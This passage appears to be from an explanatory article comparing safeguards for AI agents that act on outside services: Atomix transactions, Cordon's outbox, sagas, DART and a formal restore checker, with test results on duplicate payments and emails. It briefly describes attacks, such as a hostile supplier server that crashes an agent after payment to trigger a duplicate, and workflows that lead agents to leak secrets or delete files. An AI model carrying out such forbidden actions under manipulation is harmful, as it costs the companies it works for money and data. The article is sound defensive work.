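Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, so the agent gets the providers' real confirmations. It holds the email and returns a queued status to the agent. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

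Atomix calls such a group of actions a transaction. Once the agent's calls have finished, the harness seals the transaction so that nothing more can join it. Atomix then has to check that no earlier transaction is still working on the same things. It gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for every resource *r* that a transaction reads or changes. The transaction may finish only when

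$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ reads or changes}$$

Suppose transaction 7 may cancel a customer's order and transaction 8 would change the order's delivery address. The frontier for that order reaches 8 only after transaction 7 has finished, so transaction 8 waits. If transaction 7 did cancel the order, Atomix finds that transaction 8 relied on an old version, aborts it and retries it from the new state. Atomix counts only the versions it has written itself, so if a colleague cancels the order on the shop's website, the count stays the same and Atomix does not detect the change.

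Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a set of simulated retail tasks. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, practically tied with restoring a checkpoint and running again, which completed 16. Mohammadi and colleagues call the second method "Checkpoint-Replay", although it re-executes calls. None of the six other methods completed more than 7% of the tasks.

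The difference appeared when the agent had an email to send. In 500 trials per method, a problem such as a failed tool or a timeout should have stopped the email.

| Method | Emails sent that should not have gone out |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing completed actions afterward | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email labeled as reversible by mistake | 300 |
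| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not stop unwanted emails by blocking everything. Two other methods also let no unwanted email through. In one of them, Try-Confirm-Cancel, the agent makes a provisional request and later confirms or cancels it. This method needed about 50 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all the competing methods for the comparison, so the table does not measure the actual LangGraph or Temporal products.

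Atomix relies on the developer to describe correctly what each tool does, as the fourth row of the table shows. In a separate test of errors in these descriptions, a wrong label let 17 of 200 irreversible actions escape. Describing the affected resources too narrowly caused 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while describing them too broadly only made agents wait longer.

In another test, closer to the double payment, Mohammadi and colleagues killed the program 50 times at each of four points around an action. No action happened twice, but in the 100 trials where the program was killed before the action, the action never happened. For a $500 invoice, this would mean a missed payment that somebody has to discover. These were small tests of a prototype on one machine, and the researchers do not claim exactly-once behavior across several machines.

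Most of the idempotency keys that Mohammadi and colleagues list for their tools include the transaction's number, and Atomix gives an aborted transaction a new number on retry. A new key is correct if Atomix has undone the first attempt. But if the first payment stands, the bank receives a new key and pays again, so a payment tool should take its key from the invoice.

### Cordon and its outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's file changes and messages until the task ends. While the agent works, Cordon writes the changes to a shadow copy of the files, which looks to the agent like the real ones. Messages and requests to outside services go into an outbox, where each entry records the destination, the content, the permission, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has sent it. At the end, Cordon examines the whole task and either applies the changes and sends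 the messages or discards everything.

Examining the whole task can reveal dangers that no single call shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Reading logs and telling the team about an outage are both normal. Cordon tracks which earlier results each result came from, so it can detect that the message derives from logs containing a secret, even if the summary no longer includes the exact text of the key.

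What Cordon does after a crash depends on how far the task had got:

| State before the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Task prepared, nothing carried out | Cancels it |
| Some commands carried out | Asks a person to review it |
| Final check under way | Checks again |
| File changes approved but not fully applied | Finishes them if the files still match its record, otherwise rolls them back |
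| Message or request waiting in the outbox | Leaves it waiting |
| Message or request already sent | Does not send it again without evidence that the first one failed |

The last row amounts to the "payment started, outcome unknown" record that an ordinary checkpoint lacks. If the machine crashes just after Cordon sends a payment, Cordon stops and keeps the details for an audit or a correction. This prevents a duplicate payment to the supplier, but someone still has to check the bank's ledger.

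Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 before the forbidden action and detected another five only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around combinations of steps that single-call checks tend to miss, so the result doesn't show that Cordon would stop every attack they had not thought of. When a person approved every risky task, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

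In separate rollback tests, Cordon left no unwanted file differences and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. Two ordinary Git commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences. None of these tests repeated a payment, so the evidence for how Cordon handles duplicates comes from its published rules, not from measurement.

### Actions that cannot wait

Some actions have to happen before the agent can continue. An agent that rents a server needs its address to install anything on it, and an agent that requests a new access key needs the key. Neither can continue if its request is only queued. Atomix therefore makes reservations immediately and relies on cancelling them if the task fails.

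Other actions are too urgent to hold back. An alert to a hospital loses its value if it waits for the rest of a long task, and the last seat on a flight may sell out in the meantime. A system also cannot hold back actions that bypass it. If a plug-in sends an email directly, the email never enters Cordon's outbox. Cordon either blocks tools that cannot describe their effects or records that they acted outside its control.

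A task may also contain two irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer and a letter to a customer. The system must release them one at a time, so the second may fail after the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can prevent this, because a bank and a mail server have no common way to commit together. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which action took effect.

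Holding back a payment would disrupt the attack in which a supplier's server crashes the agent after receiving the money. The server cannot confirm a payment that has not been sent, so the agent can only check for a receipt after the payment's transaction has finished. If the agent fails at that point, the payment is no longer part of an unfinished task. But if a developer labels the payment as reversible because refunds exist, Atomix sends it immediately. The hostile server can then make the task fail after receiving the money, and the company has to rely on getting a refund.

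### Why a refund is not an undo

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to run a long task as a series of smaller transactions. Each transaction *T* takes effect immediately and has a matching compensation *C*, an action meant to reverse it. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

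To undo a trip booking, the system would cancel the rental car, then the hotel, then the flight. Each service has to allow cancellation, and the system has to keep a record of what it booked.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to groups of agents that plan together. It records which operation depends on which to work out what to reverse after a failure. It also stores the reasons for decisions and the information each compensation needs, and keeps this transaction record separate from the agents' prompts. An agent whose conversation no longer mentions a hotel booking can therefore still cancel it. This helps after a restore only if the restore leaves the record unchanged.

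Compensation can correct the final balance after a double charge, but it does not erase the second charge. Suppose a company has $800 and pays a $500 invoice twice. The account falls to minus $200, and the bank charges a $30 overdraft fee. Three days later, the supplier returns $500. The company has now made a net payment of one invoice, but it has lost $30 and may have missed other payments in the meantime. Its ledger also shows two payments and a refund instead of a single payment.

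Someone also has to start the refund, and the restored agent has no record of the first payment. A supplier who caused the duplicate on purpose has no reason to return the money. An email has no compensating action, since a second email asking the reader to ignore the first does not undo it.

A restore can also repeat the compensation. Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $500 twice, notices the error and refunds $500, then crashes before it records the refund. If the restored agent refunds another $500, the customer gets the goods for free. Refunds therefore need idempotency keys as much as payments do.

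Compensations sometimes fail, and a poorly designed system may still report success. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made compensations fail and compared each result with the label their system, Atomix, gave it. Atomix labeled all 600 transactions in the hardest setting correctly, including 43 with effects that had not been fully undone. With labeling turned off, it wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean. Correct labels don't return the money, but the company can use them to find the transactions that need follow-up.

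### Refusing a restore that would break later work

Another approach is to examine a restore before it takes effect. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings. One part of the task reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the first part turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The framework could rerun only that part, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

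DART tests whether a failed piece of work can go back by itself. It records each piece separately, with its inputs, its outputs and checkpoints at points that people have reviewed beforehand. A reviewed point qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- DART can tell exactly which piece of work it belongs to.
- The piece has reached a complete result there that it can hand on.
- Going back would rerun only that piece.
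- The rules for the piece's outside effects allow it.

Before restoring, DART also checks whether any later work that used the failed piece's output has already finished. In the meeting example, the invitations were based on the list of times and have already been sent, so DART blocks the restore.

In one group of tests, a scheduling task failed after later work was already final. Rerunning the whole task worked but repeated 29 actions and took about 35 seconds. Returning to the start of the failed piece did not work. DART restored a later checkpoint, repeated one action and took about one second. Yang and colleagues also compared DART in four settings with a recovery program they built on LangGraph. The LangGraph program succeeded in three but failed every time in the scheduling setting that depended on completed later work.

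Across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. Automated checks written to the researchers' own specifications found no unsafe restores and no unnecessary blocks, but no independent group of reviewers judged the cases. With samples this small, the true rates could still be as high as about 10% for unsafe restores and 26% for unnecessary blocks.

A bigger concern is that DART runs the whole task again after blocking a restore. This sends the meeting invitations a second time, and if the task includes a $500 payment, it repeats the payment unless the bank recognizes the duplicate. Yang and colleagues describe the complete rerun as always safe, but it is safe in the sense that no later step keeps using an outdated result. For an agent that acts on outside services, the fallback needs the same protection as any other re-execution.

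DART also starts only when it observes a failure, such as an error or a timeout, so it doesn't respond to a double payment that the bank accepts. And someone has to define the pieces, their outputs and the rules for their effects in advance. This is realistic for a fixed booking process but much harder for an agent that chooses freely among hundreds of tools.

### One laptop and two suppliers

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* goes further than DART and presents a checker that decides exactly whether it is safe to fork, restore or merge a running task. A merge brings a branch back into the main run. In the paper's main example, an agent buys one laptop for a school, which has approved one purchase. The agent may order from supplier L or supplier R, but it may pay only one of them and may request shipment only after paying.

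The runtime keeps a log of everything it has authorized. Write *r* for reserving the budget, *a* for the approval, *p* with the supplier's letter for a payment, and *s* for the shipment. The policy allows two complete sequences, and the log must always match the beginning of at least one of them:

$$r\,a\,p_L\,s \qquad \text{or} \qquad r\,a\,p_R\,s$$

The agent saves a checkpoint after reserving the budget. One possible run then looks like this:

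| Event | Log | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The school approves one purchase | *r a* | New authorization |
| The agent asks to fork and consider both suppliers | *r a* | Accepted, because an order from either one can still be completed |
| The agent pays supplier R | *r a p*<sub>R</sub> | New authorization |
| The agent restores the checkpoint and asks for approval again | *r a p*<sub>R</sub> | The call reuses the first approval |
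| The agent tries to pay supplier L | *r a p*<sub>R</sub> | Refused, because no allowed sequence contains both payments |

An ordinary duplicate check would miss the last problem because paying L and paying R are different actions, and only the policy connects them. A merge that still depends on an order from L would fail for the same reason.

To reach a decision, the checker needs four facts from a record that the agent cannot change:

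1. The structure of the task and the results that it must still be able to reach. At the fork, these are an order from L and an order from R.
2. Which calls refer to the same action. The approval call after the restore is a copy of the first one, while the two payments are separate actions.
3. What the runtime has already authorized and how far each branch has got.
4. Which rules apply to a call that arrives while the change is taking effect.

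The second fact distinguishes identical requests that have different meanings. When a restore copies part of the task, the runtime records which original action each copied call belongs to, rather than comparing the text of the calls. Without these links, even a complete list of calls and authorizations would not show whether a restored call to "approve purchase 42" is the old approval or a request for a new one.

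The checker then lists every way to finish the changed task within the policy. It removes any order of calls that could leave no safe way to complete a required result. If any orders remain, it accepts the change and permits all of them. Otherwise, it rejects the change and returns a proof that another program can verify.

If the policy rules out supplier R, the checker rejects the fork rather than removing R from it. The agent could still complete the purchase safely through L, but it asked for a fork in which both suppliers remained possible, and silently dropping R would change the task. The checker may leave out a required result only if the result is already finished or whoever required it agrees to give it up.

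Two plans can also be safe separately but unsafe together. For example, a company might normally approve a software release before deploying it, but in an emergency deploy first and file a report afterward. The policy allows both procedures but forbids approval after deployment. The checker rejects a task that must keep both available, because deploying first would prevent the normal procedure from finishing, while forbidding the agent to deploy first would prevent the emergency procedure from starting.

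An answer can go out of date while other calls are still running, so the runtime checks the record again just before the change takes effect. It switches to the new rules in a single step, which means a payment arriving at that moment falls entirely under either the old rules or the new ones.

The researchers checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Six Lean modules cover the checker for finite tasks, all six forms of fork, restore and merge, calls that run at the same time, the switch to new rules, and the claim that safety survives later changes. The researchers also ran nineteen tests on the working program and took measurements with between 2 and 128 possible results.

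These proofs depend on an accurate record. Every tool call has to pass through the runtime and identify its registered place in the task. If a developer links a payment to the wrong action, the checker will apply its rules correctly to false information. The policy also has to cover every relevant condition. A rule that only requires a scan before a release would be satisfied in the Hermes attack, even though the scan had examined different files.

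The checker controls which calls the agent may make, but its guarantee covers only authorization. A call counts as processed once the runtime authorizes it, even if the bank never receives the request. If the machine crashes after authorization but before the request reaches the bank, the log is correct, but the supplier may not have been paid. Resending the payment under the same authorization is then the right step, provided that the bank can recognize a repeat.

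### Comparing the designs

A company whose agent pays invoices would probably need a combination of safeguards. Durable execution can preserve the original request through a crash, and a record of spent approvals can stop a rewound agent from reusing one, but the bank still has to recognize repeated requests. In the table, "key" means an idempotency key.

| Design | Duplicate actions | Spent approvals | Changed outside state | Dependence on the outside service |
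|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Returns recorded results, but may repeat an action whose result it never recorded | The developer has to add a check | Recorded results may be out of date | Key for interrupted actions |
| AgentRewind | Does not rerun actions from before the checkpoint, but later ones can happen again | No specific protection | Restores only files | Key for any outside action after the checkpoint |
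| REMIT | Keeps an effect log and lets one process resume | Lets one process claim each approval | No specific protection | Key when a confirmation goes missing |
| Atomix | None in small crash tests, but some actions never happened | The developer can add a check before release | Notices only changes made through Atomix | Cancellation for actions it sends early |
| Cordon | Does not resend without evidence that the first attempt failed | Ties each approval to one task, action, destination and period | Checks permissions and local files before committing | Evidence of what happened, or a person to find out |
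| Sagas and SagaLLM | Correct a duplicate only after someone finds it | No specific protection | May make a reversal impossible | A refund, cancellation or similar action |
| DART | Can block a partial restore, but a full rerun may repeat everything | No specific protection | Protects later work within the same task | Key for a full rerun |
| Exact checker | Reuses the first authorization, but cannot tell whether the action finished | Keeps them spent after a restore | Knows only what its record contains | Key or status check after an interrupted call |
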